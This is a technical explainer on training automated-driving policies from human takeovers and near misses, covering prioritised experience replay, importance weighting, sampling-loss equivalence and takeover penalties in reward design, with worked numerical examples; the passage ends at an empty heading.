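# Learning to drive from human takeovers and near misses: replay weighting and reward design

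## Why does a driving policy need help to learn from rare danger?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In automated driving, the program learns a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to steering, throttle and braking. The policy improves by training on a record of past driving, almost all of which is uneventful. A truck that brakes without warning, or a drift towards the kerb at speed, fills a few seconds in hours of data, yet the car's safety depends largely on what it does in those seconds.

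Two kinds of event help identify rare dangerous moments. In a takeover, a human (or an expert program standing in for one) replaces the policy's action with their own. A near miss is a moment that a chosen risk measure rates as close to a collision or a road departure, though neither occurs. Researchers try to give both more influence on training, either by replaying them more often or by turning them into rewards and value labels. They aim to reduce failures in rare danger without worsening nominal driving, which means ordinary low-risk driving judged by progress, comfort and success on common routes.

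### Reinforcement learning on a stretch of road

Suppose a car is closing on a slower truck. Ten times a second, the policy receives the state, which here is the car's speed, its position in the lane and the gap to the truck. It returns an action, such as a steering angle and a braking force. The car moves and a new state follows. A reward function, which the designer writes in advance, scores the step, for example +1 for normal progress and −100 for a collision. The state, the executed action, the reward and the next state form one transition.

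The policy should maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the −100 reward for a crash ten seconds (100 steps) ahead adds about −37 to the return. If the crash is a minute ahead, it adds only about −0.24.

Nobody can drive every possible future to its end to find out what braking now is worth, so the algorithm trains a neural network, the critic, to estimate it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, define the critic's value Q(s, a) as the expected return when the car performs action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a slightly better-informed one a step later. The gap between them is the temporal-difference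 error, or TD error:

δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there. Suppose the critic estimates the value of holding speed at 60. The truck then brakes, the step still earns +1, and the critic values the new situation at 40. The TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 40 − 60 = −19.4. Training lowers the old estimate towards 40.6. As similar transitions recur, the lower value spreads back to earlier states, where the car still had room to slow down.

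A second network, the actor, chooses the action, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly. In an emergency, the actor therefore depends on how the critic ranks braking against swerving. Fujimoto and colleagues describe how small errors accumulate through the one-step updates until the critic may rate a bad state as valuable. The actor then moves towards that state, and the next round of training can reinforce the mistake. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and builds its target from the lower of the two estimates.

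### Why a human's driving is usable data

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are on-policy: they need new samples from the current policy for nearly every update. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, single this out as one cause of the enormous amounts of data that such methods consume. Their own algorithm, soft actor-critic, is off-policy, as is TD3, so it can reuse old experience. (Soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, which keeps it exploring.)

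Off-policy learning works with a human at the wheel because the TD error is calculated the same way whether the current policy, last week's policy or a person chose the action. The term Q(s, a) concerns whichever action the car executed, and the reward and next state are what followed. Only π(s′) refers to the current policy, and the algorithm can recompute it at any time. If a human brakes hard behind the truck, the transition records that braking hard at this gap led to a safer state, and the critic can raise its value for braking there.

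*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on this property. At each step, the car executes the human's action if the human has taken control, and the policy's action otherwise. The system keeps both kinds of transition in one store, with a flag to tell them apart, and trains the critic on both.

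A replay buffer stores past experience for reuse in training. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network on video games using a buffer of the most recent million frames, from which each update drew 32 transitions at random. They give several reasons for this design. Each step of experience can be used in many updates. Random draws break up the correlation between consecutive frames, which closely resemble one another. And a policy that trains only on its current behaviour can get caught in a loop, since that behaviour determines its next data. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still describes uniform sampling from the last N examples as the usual practice. It also lists off-policy learning as one element of the "deadly triad", which can make values diverge when all three elements are combined.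 The other two are neural-network estimates and one-step updates, so reusing data alongside them carries some risk to stability.

### What a takeover records, and what a near miss records

A takeover gives the learner a judgement and usually a correction. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use the example of a rally car that starts to skid off the track. The expert takes the wheel, recovers the car and hands control back. The learner can infer that the state before the takeover was bad, and it also gets a near-optimal path back to a good one. Spencer and colleagues also use the time between takeovers, treating the policy's driving as good enough as long as the expert leaves the wheel alone.

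In reinforcement learning, a takeover that prevents a collision also keeps the −100 collision penalty out of the replay buffer. The critic is trained on the human's braking and the safe outcome, with no data on what the policy's own action would have led to. Designers often add a penalty at the moment of takeover for this reason.

Wu and colleagues expect humans to take over when the policy is about to do something catastrophic, but also when it is stuck in a poor habit that it cannot get out of by itself. For example, a car that waits forever behind a parked van may trigger a takeover even though nobody is at risk.

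A near miss can be detected without a human. The designer computes a measure of risk from the car's sensors or the simulator's records and chooses a threshold for what counts as a near miss. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. If a truck is 30 metres ahead and the gap is shrinking at 10 metres per second, the car will hit it in three seconds unless one of them changes speed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the lowest time to collision in a simulated drive as its main example of a continuous safety measure, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold in normal traffic. Such a measure shows how close the car came to a collision, but not what it should have done instead, or whether the policy caused the danger or escaped it skilfully.

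Liu and Feng argue in their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that crash data alone are not enough to train a driving policy. The policy also needs close calls that the car survived, so that training reflects both the penalty for failing and the reward for escaping. They add that much of a trajectory that ends in a crash may be harmless until another road user does something hostile, and that a policy learns little about safety from those earlier steps.

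### Copying the expert instead

If the human supplies the right action, the simplest approach is to copy it. Imitation learning trains a learner to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. In its plain form, behavioural cloning, the learner trains on recordings of expert driving and never uses a reward.

A policy trained by imitation makes mistakes that carry it into states the expert never visited. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each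 state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these examples added to the data. They tested it on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Under plain imitation, more laps of expert driving brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off the track.

DAgger's guarantee that mistakes grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, holds only if a single wrong action does little harm once the expert resumes control. On a kart track, the expert can steer back to the middle, but perhaps nobody can recover half a second before an impact.

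DAgger is also awkward for human drivers, who must either give steering angles for a car they don't control or share the wheel with a program that switches control at random. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until the human judges the state unsafe. The human then drives back to safety without interruption, and the algorithm records labels only during that recovery. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 test samples on the real car, behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Kelly and colleagues say that the small amount of test driving limits the statistical significance of these results. The simulator results are better evidence, and they show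 HG-DAgger learning faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

Corrections made up almost half of the training data in HG-DAgger. The learner started with 10,000 ordinary expert labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds, nearly all of them from recoveries. The last round fell short because the improved policy seldom needed a takeover. Reinforcement learning keeps everything the policy does, good and bad, because the critic learns by comparing consequences. It can therefore learn how much worse one action is than another, and in principle find a better action than the human did, whereas imitation learns only from what the human chose. But the human's few seconds of driving are then stored in the same buffer as hours of the policy's own.

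### The dilution problem in numbers

Suppose the buffer holds 30,000 transitions, which is 50 minutes at ten steps a second, and 300 of them are takeover steps. A batch of 128 transitions sampled uniformly then contains 128 × 300 / 30,000 = 1.28 takeover steps on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. If the 300 steps come from ten takeovers of three seconds each, the buffer holds only ten takeover onsets, the first steps at which the human overrode the policy. Uniform sampling then draws an onset about once in 23 batches.

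The algorithm still sees the rare dangerous transitions. If it draws one batch per driving step and the buffer keeps a constant size, it replays each transition 128 times on average before newer data push it out. But dangerous transitions make up only a small share of the data it samples. Because the loss is an average over the batch, training can reduce it more by refining the networks' estimates for an empty road than by correcting their estimates for the truck, at least while the networks can't fit everything at once. Wu and colleagues describe small sets of human demonstrations as "submerged" in the data that the policy generates itself.

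The problem gets worse as the policy improves. If it drives another 270,000 steps without a takeover, a buffer large enough to hold them all yields one takeover step in about eight batches. A buffer that keeps only the latest 30,000 steps loses every takeover within the first 30,000 of those. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues acknowledged both defects in their replay memory, which did not distinguish important transitions from others and always overwrote old ones with recent ones. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) offered an early solution by drawing some transitions more often than others.

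One per cent is high compared with rates on real roads. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint cites California's report for 2021, in which test cars disengaged their automation about 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per mile, or once in 50,000 miles. In the published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) write that the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks is often more than a million to one, and that existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one.

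They also prove a small theorem about how rarity affects training. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters, which it estimates from a batch of samples. Suppose ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so that they add only noise, and suppose the typical size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is dangerous. Then setting the ordinary samples' contributions to zero leaves the average estimate unchanged, while keeping them makes its variance at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of dangerous samples. That factor is at least 100 if one per cent of samples are dangerous, and at least a million if one in a million are.

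Training a driving policy on danger alone would be a mistake, although the theorem seems to support it. In Liu and Feng's worked example, a safety-testing model learns to steer the surrounding traffic into hostile manoeuvres, and it plausibly learns nothing from quiet stretches of road. A driving policy does learn from them, because it has to keep its lane and merge politely. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails, and discarding ordinary data would change what the policy learns.

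### Where a designer can act

The designer can correct the imbalance in three ways. The first is to change how samples are drawn, for example by drawing takeover steps ten times as often as uniform sampling would. The second is to change the reward, for example by subtracting a penalty at each takeover onset or whenever time to collision falls below a limit. The third is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Wu and colleagues add a term for human samples, ω‖aᴴ − π(s)‖², which grows with the distance between the human's action aᴴ and the policy's action π(s), and so trains the actor to copy the human. The constant ω sets the strength of this term.

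Drawing a transition more often changes how much it influences the networks' training, and multiplying its loss by a constant has much the same effect on average. A new reward changes the value the critic estimates, so even a perfect critic would produce different estimates. The copying term doesn't use the critic. The system of Wu and colleagues combines all three, as do many later ones, so a good result for such a system doesn't by itself show how much the sampling contributed.

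Most of the experiments take place in simulators, where a crash does no real damage. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of urban driving that renders streets, weather and sensors in detail. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls CARLA a standard platform. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator that gives up realistic images for speed, running at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC. It assembles endless new roads from standard blocks or imports real ones, and it includes a task that penalizes each collision.

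Any of the three corrections can overshoot. If takeover steps fill half of each batch of 128, the number of other steps falls from about 127 to 64, and a policy that trains mostly on emergencies may start to brake for shadows. A test of only dangerous scenes would probably not reveal this, since even a car that never moved would pass without a collision. The same policy therefore also has to complete ordinary routes at a reasonable speed and without needless braking.

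## What does prioritised replay change, and what bias does it bring?

Prioritised experience replay draws a stored transition more often when the critic predicted it badly. Replaying an empty road improves the critic little, but its estimate for a truck that braked without warning may still be far off. Schaul, Quan and colleagues developed the method on video games in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on its formulas to train language models.

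### From TD error to sampling probability

Ideally, a transition's priority would be the amount the critic can still learn from it, but nobody can measure that directly. The method uses the size of the latest TD error instead:

p = |δ| + ε

The small constant ε gives even a transition with zero error some chance of another draw. The probability of drawing transition i is then

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

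where the sum runs over the whole buffer. The exponent α sets the strength of the effect: α = 0 gives uniform sampling, and α = 1 makes the probability proportional to the priority.

In the earlier buffer, 300 of the 30,000 transitions are takeover steps. Suppose the TD error is 19.4 on every takeover step, as in the truck example, and 0.5 on all the others. With α = 0.6, which Schaul and colleagues chose after a coarse search, the algorithm draws a takeover step (19.4 / 0.5)^0.6 ≈ 9 times as often as an ordinary one. A batch of 128 then contains about 10.6 takeover steps on average, compared with 1.28 under uniform sampling. With α = 1, it would contain about 36.

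Prioritised replay samples takeover steps more often because the critic's prediction error on them is large, not because they are dangerous. Once the critic predicts the outcome of the human's braking well, the priority of these steps falls to about that of other steps. Some later systems therefore include the human's action or a risk score in the priority.

A new transition has no TD error yet, so the algorithm gives it the highest priority recorded so far. It therefore treats a new takeover step and a new stretch of empty road the same until it first draws them. After each draw, the algorithm trains on the transition and stores its latest error as the new priority.

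Adding up a million priorities before every draw would be slow, so the program keeps them in a sum-tree. Suppose four transitions have values of pᵢ^α equal to 1, 2, 5 and 8. The tree holds these values in its leaves, their pairwise sums (3 and 13) one level up, and the total, 16, at the root. To draw a transition, the program picks a random number between 0 and 16, say 6. Because 6 is more than the left-hand sum of 3, the program takes the right-hand branch and subtracts 3. The remaining 3 is less than 5, so it selects the third transition, which had a 5-in-16 chance of being drawn. With a million transitions, a draw takes about 20 steps.

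Schaul and colleagues decided against always replaying the transition with the largest error, although that would be simpler, because a transition with a small error on its first visit might never be replayed, and a noisy reward could keep the same few transitions at the top. They also tested a version that uses only the rank of each error, p = 1/rank, so the size of an extreme error doesn't matter.

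"Prioritized Experience Replay" uses a toy problem to show how much prioritisation can speed up learning when useful events are rare. In this problem, the "Blind Cliffwalk", a wrong action at any of n steps ends the attempt, and only a complete run of right actions earns a reward. The buffer contains every possible sequence of actions, so exactly one transition carries the reward. At n = 16, that is one in 131,070. Both the proportional and the rank-based versions needed far fewer updates than uniform replay to learn the values, and the differences between methods reached several orders of magnitude.

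Adding proportional prioritised replay to Double DQN, a strong algorithm at the time, raised the median score across 57 Atari games from 111% to 128% of human level. The combination matched the median performance of Double DQN with uniform replay in 38% of the training time.

### A crash drawn ten times as often

Suppose overtaking in a certain situation yields +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −10 in the other, a crash. The true mean is (99 − 10) / 100 = 0.89. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average of the outcomes in its training batches. If the algorithm draws the crash ten times as often as each of the other cases, this average becomes (99 − 100) / 109 ≈ −0.01. If staying behind always yields 0.5, the policy will now stay behind, although overtaking has the higher mean reward under the designer's scoring. Uniform sampling would give about the same estimate if the designer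 had scored the crash at −100.

The estimate shifts because one action in one state has several possible outcomes and replay oversamples one of them. If the critic's input showed which gaps were about to close, the crash and the safe passes would be different states with separate values. Replaying the crash more often would then leave both values unchanged, provided the network could represent them separately.

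To offset the bias, the method multiplies each sample's update by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. The program also divides all weights by the largest one, so that a weight can only shrink an update. With β = 1, each draw of the crash counts one tenth as much as a draw of a safe pass, and the estimate returns to (99 − 10 × 0.1 × 10) / 100 = 0.89. With β = 0.4, it counts about 0.4 times as much, and the estimate is 0.57.

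Schaul and colleagues raise β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training. They reason that a small bias hardly matters early on, when the policy and its values are changing so much, and that the updates need to be unbiased mainly near the end. A car that keeps learning after release has no end of training, so its designer would have to choose when β should reach 1 and fully correct the bias.

### Learning sooner or becoming more averse

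If gᵢ is the update that transition i calls for, the average update under prioritised sampling with full correction is

Σᵢ P(i) × (1 / (N · P(i))) × gᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ

With full correction, the sampling probabilities cancel, so the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, except that dividing by the largest weight changes the overall step size. Prioritising therefore changes only how far individual batches differ from that average, and so how quickly the critic learns.

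Prioritised replay can speed up learning considerably. Suppose that one transition in 100 produces an update of 10 and the rest produce none. Under uniform sampling, a draw gives an update of 10 once in 100 times. If the algorithm draws the important transition ten times as often as each of the others and fully corrects for the extra draws, it gets an update of 1.09 about once in 11 times. The average update is 0.1 either way, but the variance falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Schaul and colleagues say the smaller steps also help, because a gradient is reliable only close to the network's current parameters.

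In a few Atari games run with full correction from start to finish, learning began more slowly than with uncorrected prioritising but was less likely to settle too early on a poor strategy. On average, the results were better than with uniform replay.

A designer who wants the policy to take more account of danger may want it to learn the value of dangerous situations sooner, or to give up more progress to avoid them. Fully corrected replay helps only with learning sooner. Making the policy more averse to danger requires changing what it optimises. Incomplete correction also changes this, but by an amount that nobody chose and that depends on α, β and the errors at the time. A larger crash penalty has a similar effect, but the designer sets it openly and other people can check it.

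Prioritised replay can change what the policy is trained to optimise even when the critic is fully corrected. Double DQN has no actor and picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its importance weights apply only to value estimates. TD3 and soft actor-critic normally train the actor on the same batch as the critic. If the programmer omits the weights from the actor's loss, dangerous states make up a larger share of the actor's training than of the buffer.

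Changing how often each state is drawn wouldn't change the final policy of an actor that could find the best action in every state separately, but a limited actor has to compromise between states. Suppose the policy can't tell a shadow from a box on the road in its camera images. Out of 100 such images, 99 show shadows, where the right braking force is 0, and one shows a box, where it is 1. If the loss is the squared distance from the right force, the best single response is 0.01. If the algorithm draws the box ten times as often without correction, the best response rises to about 0.09, and the car brakes harder for every shadow. A limited critic must also compromise between regions.

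Sometimes the designer wants this shift. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on a balanced set. Prioritised sampling with no correction made fewer errors than uniform sampling. It performed almost as well as a network whose loss counted the rare digits 100 times as much, although it had no information about which digits were rare. But the designers knew that the test would count all ten digits equally, whereas a driving policy will mostly be used on ordinary roads.

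### Changing the sampling changes the loss

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. Any loss with non-uniform sampling has the same expected gradient as some other loss with uniform sampling. The conversion multiplies each sample's gradient by its priority and divides by the average priority.

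In prioritised replay the priority depends on the error itself, so the multiplication changes the shape of the loss. Squared error has a gradient proportional to |δ|. The priority multiplies this by |δ|^α and the importance weight by |δ|^(−αβ). The combined gradient belongs to a loss that grows as

|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

With full correction the exponent is 2, and the critic learns the mean. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 2.36, so large errors influence the estimate more than they would in a mean. If priorities in the overtaking example follow the errors instead of a fixed factor of ten, the critic's estimate settles at about 0.64 with these values of α and β, and at 0.41 with no correction.

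Fujimoto and colleagues blame this pull towards outliers for the poor results of prioritised replay in continuous control, where the policy sets quantities such as a steering angle and the critic usually minimises squared error. In their Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, and suspected that this removed outliers. If a driving agent receives a reward of −100 for a collision and nothing is clipped, a single crash can dominate the priorities.

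Fujimoto and colleagues propose a corrected version of prioritised replay called LAP. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, and sets the priority to the larger of |δ|^α and 1. Together, these changes remove the need for importance weights and keep the equivalent exponent at 2 or below. They also derive PAL, a loss that gives the same expected gradient as LAP under uniform sampling. Comparing the two shows how much the sampling itself contributes.

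LAP and PAL showed no meaningful difference on five simulated robot tasks with TD3. In the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, TD3 scored about 6,440 on average. Standard prioritised replay lowered this to 5,630, while LAP raised it to 7,860 and PAL to 8,270. The improvement therefore came from the changed loss, and the sampling added little.

Sampling mattered more on ten Atari games, where LAP had a median gain of 24% over Double DQN and PAL had one of 7%. Fujimoto and colleagues say this is unsurprising because some of these games have sparse rewards or delayed consequences. Driving has the continuous actions of the robot tasks and the rare, delayed penalties of some Atari games, so neither result is enough to predict how much sampling will matter for driving.

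Reducing the influence of outliers also has a drawback when the outlier is a crash. With α = 0.6, LAP's loss would put the value of overtaking at about 0.96, above the true 0.89. Using absolute error throughout, with uniform sampling, would give the median outcome, +1, which ignores the crash. Fujimoto and colleagues consider the median a reasonable target because it is robust to errors in the network's own estimates, but a designer worried about a one-in-a-hundred crash would probably disagree.

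### Stale priorities and unlearnable noise

The algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. Suppose a car followed the truck at a steady distance for five seconds before the truck braked. At first these transitions have small errors, because the critic has not yet learned that the situation leads to danger. Once the critic lowers its estimate for the moment of braking, the errors for the earlier transitions grow, but their stored priorities remain low. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) calls this the problem of outdated priorities. Schaul and colleagues suggest adding a transition's error to the priority of the step before it, so that lower estimates spread to earlier steps more quickly, or gradually raising the priority of transitions that have not been drawn for a long time.

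*Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* also identifies poor coverage as a limitation, since the buffer may contain only a small part of the possible states. No sampling scheme can replay an event that isn't in the buffer, such as a collision that takeovers have always prevented.

A large TD error can also come from chance. Whether an oncoming driver gives way at a narrow bridge may be close to a coin toss. Even when the critic predicts the average outcome exactly, each encounter still produces a large error, so the algorithm keeps replaying these encounters when there is nothing left to learn from them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with five simulated slot machines that have the same average payout, but each has more variable payouts than the last. Sampling by TD error favoured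 the noisiest machines and neglected the steadiest, which made the estimates of the average payout less accurate.

Their alternative priority separates the uncertainty that more training could remove, E, from the randomness that it could not, A:

p = ½ log(1 + E/A)

Each critic in an ensemble is trained to predict a range of possible returns. E combines the disagreement among the critics with the squared distance between their average prediction and the training target. A measures the spread of returns that the critics predict on average. With E = 4 and A = 1, the replay priority is 0.80, but if A rises to 100 and E stays the same, the priority falls to 0.02.

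On 57 Atari games, this priority gave a higher median score than TD-error priorities, even when both were used with the same kind of ensemble. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues averaged only three runs per game and did not test driving. An overtaking manoeuvre that occasionally ends in a crash has a wide spread of outcomes, so dividing by A could lower the priority of the kind of event a safety designer wants to study.

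Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, doubt that noise is the main problem. They reduced the noise by replacing each TD error with a learned estimate of its average, but this only matched uniform replay on standard small control problems.

Their other experiments suggest that the neural network itself causes problems. They tested a row of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where prioritising should help. When the critic kept a separate table entry for each state and only evaluated a fixed policy, all the prioritised versions learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the advantage shrank, and the simplest version became less accurate early in training.

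Panahi and colleagues suggest that prioritised replay drew the rewarded step so often that the network overestimated the value of nearby states. These overestimates produced new errors, which led to more draws. If the episode ended in a crash instead of a reward, the same process could spread low values to nearby safe states. When the agent also had to learn a policy, no prioritised version consistently beat uniform replay. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) likewise found no gain in accuracy on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, while the average running time rose from 20 seconds to about two minutes.

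### When the actor learns from the critic's worst estimates

Transitions with large errors are useful for training the critic because they show where its estimates are poor. Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* that a batch full of these transitions therefore trains the actor where the critic's estimates are least reliable.

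One study tested prioritised replay with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each method. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on two of them, a four-legged robot and a running "cheetah". On two others, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander, TD3 with prioritised replay failed to learn a useful policy.

Lorasdagi and colleagues' remedy, DPER, trains the actor and critic on separate batches. The critic receives a prioritised batch. For the actor, DPER draws a few uniform batches, compares the stored actions with those the current policy would choose, and keeps the batch in which they match best. DPER learned on all six tasks and did better than both alternatives on most of them, although the main comparison used whichever number of candidate batches worked best on each task. It still learned on every task when the critic received uniform batches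 instead, so its stability did not depend on prioritising the critic's batches. One million training steps took about 6,100 seconds with uniform replay, 13,900 with prioritised replay and 18,700 with the fastest version of DPER.

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) describes an earlier method, LA3P, which trains the actor on batches of transitions with small errors and the critic on batches with large errors. It adds that in continuous control, a slight change in an action or observation can change the value estimate sharply, even for a transition the critic has already learned well.

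DPER and LA3P both protect the actor, but with takeover data the actor would also train on fewer of the states in which the human had to correct it. DPER would tend to reject batches with many takeover steps, because the human's stored action usually differs from the policy's choice. LA3P would send the steps with the largest errors to the critic, and the critic's error is often large on takeover steps.

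## How can a takeover be turned into a reward or a value label?

A takeover that prevents a crash also keeps the crash out of the replay buffer, so the critic can't learn about it from replay alone. The designer has to add the missing information as a reward or as a label on the critic's values.

In the earlier example of a car closing on a slower truck, each ordinary step earns +1, a collision earns −100, and γ = 0.99, so endless uneventful driving has a value of 100. Suppose the policy would hold its speed at a gap where this causes a crash after ten more steps. The true value of holding speed is 9.6 for the ten steps minus 90.4 for the crash, or about −81. But the human brakes, so the buffer gains a transition in which braking led to a safe gap. The critic can only estimate the value of holding speed by generalising from other stretches of road where the car held its speed and nothing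 happened, so its estimate may be 95.

The error spreads to earlier steps. To value the previous step, the critic uses its estimate for the action the policy would choose next, which is still to hold speed, and gets 1 + 0.99 × 95 ≈ 95. It therefore values the approach to the truck almost as highly as an open road. An unsupervised policy would eventually crash and the critic would correct its estimate, but under supervision that crash may not appear in the data until the human stops supervising.

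### A penalty for the action the human blocked

An early remedy was to penalise the rejected action. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, in a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). At each step, a human saw the program's proposed action. If it was catastrophic, the human sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. In the training data, the blocked action therefore led to a penalty and a harmless next screen, as if the human were part of the game.

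The human watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then did the blocking for the rest of training. No catastrophes occurred in Pong, where the bottom of the screen was off limits, or in Space Invaders, where the player was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

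For comparison, Saunders and colleagues kept the penalty but stopped blocking. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best score the program could earn, so entering the forbidden zone could never be worthwhile. The program still kept entering it at a low rate. To find out why, they counted how often the supervised program attempted the forbidden move after it had mastered the game. It made about 0.012 attempts per episode while training continued. When they froze the network and made the program always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. They concluded that continued training was making the program forget the penalty.

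The Pong program used A3C, an on-policy algorithm without a replay buffer, so once it avoided the zone it had hardly any new examples of the penalty to learn from. A buffer that keeps old takeovers might reduce this forgetting, but we can't tell from these experiments. The Space Invaders program had a buffer of a million steps and still kept having catastrophes, but its algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points the program might gain.

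HIRL needs a human to inspect each action before it takes effect. A driver cannot do this at ten actions a second, and usually takes over after the car has begun to behave badly. Saunders and colleagues also expect HIRL to work best when a last-moment correction can prevent the catastrophe, which they say is true of only some driving catastrophes.

### A penalty that lands on the human's action

Wu and colleagues use a similar penalty in their driving system. They subtract 10 from the reward when a takeover begins, the same as for a collision, and nothing at later steps of the takeover. They reason that once the human is driving, the states the car passes through are no longer undesirable.

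The penalty should apply to the policy's mistake, but the algorithm attaches it to the human's correction. It stores the action the car executed, so the −10 goes into the same transition as the human's braking. The algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the step's ordinary reward is 0 and the critic values the safe next state at 6. The training target for braking would be 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 without the penalty, but the penalty lowers it to −4.3. If the critic's untested estimate for holding speed is 4, braking now looks like the worse action.

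This ranking does no direct harm on the takeover steps, because Wu and colleagues train the actor only to copy the human on those steps. But on the policy's own transitions, the actor follows the critic, and a critic that has learned a low value for braking in one state will tend to give braking a low value in similar states.

The penalty also reaches the approach indirectly. The critic values the step before the takeover using the action the current policy would choose at onset. At first the policy would hold speed, which the critic values at 4, so the approach still looks harmless. Once the actor has learned to copy the braking, the critic uses the value of braking, −4.3, and the approach begins to look bad. But by then the policy can brake without help, and when it does, the same action in the same state brings no penalty. The critic's input doesn't include who was driving, so it averages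 the outcomes with and without the penalty.

A designer could instead put the penalty one step earlier, on the last transition the policy produced. That transition contains the policy's own action and the state that followed, although the mistake may have happened earlier. Wu and colleagues tested their version of the penalty by removing it, and report that the penalty helps. They show this with learning curves but don't state the size of the effect.

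### Does the penalty leave the best policy unchanged?

Wu and colleagues also give a proof that the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. If the proof held, the penalty would only speed up learning and would not make the policy avoid anything more strongly.

They start from a result by Ng, Harada and Russell. A designer may assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step's reward the term

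F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions cannot change the best policy. Over a whole drive, the discounted terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), provided the potential Φ is zero wherever a drive ends. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so this remaining term is the same for every policy.

Wu and colleagues give every unacceptable state a potential of −10/γ, about −10.53 with γ = 0.95, and every other state a potential of 0. A step from an acceptable state into an unacceptable one adds 0.95 × (−10.53) − 0 = −10, which matches their penalty. A step between two acceptable states adds nothing.

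The formula and the algorithm match only if the next state is the unacceptable one. At a takeover, the human acts to prevent that state, so if the rescue works, the next state in the buffer is acceptable. The formula then gives F = 0, but the algorithm still subtracts 10. The two also differ if the car enters an unacceptable state and then leaves it, because the formula adds 10.53 when the car leaves and the algorithm does not.

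The penalty therefore lowers the total reward and can change which policy is best. Suppose a brisk merge earns 3 points more than waiting for a larger gap, but a cautious supervisor takes over in half of such merges. If the penalty averages 5 points per merge, waiting scores higher, even if every merge would have been safe.

The proof also assumes that the human's judgement of each state never varies. Wu and colleagues concede that this is hard to maintain in practice. People tire, different people judge the same scene differently, and nobody can reliably classify every camera image as acceptable or not.

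A designer may still want the penalty if the aim is a policy that avoids takeovers even if it makes less progress. But the designer then has to justify the penalty's size, as with any other part of the reward. With both penalties set to −10, a needless takeover counts as much as a collision.

### Labelling the values directly

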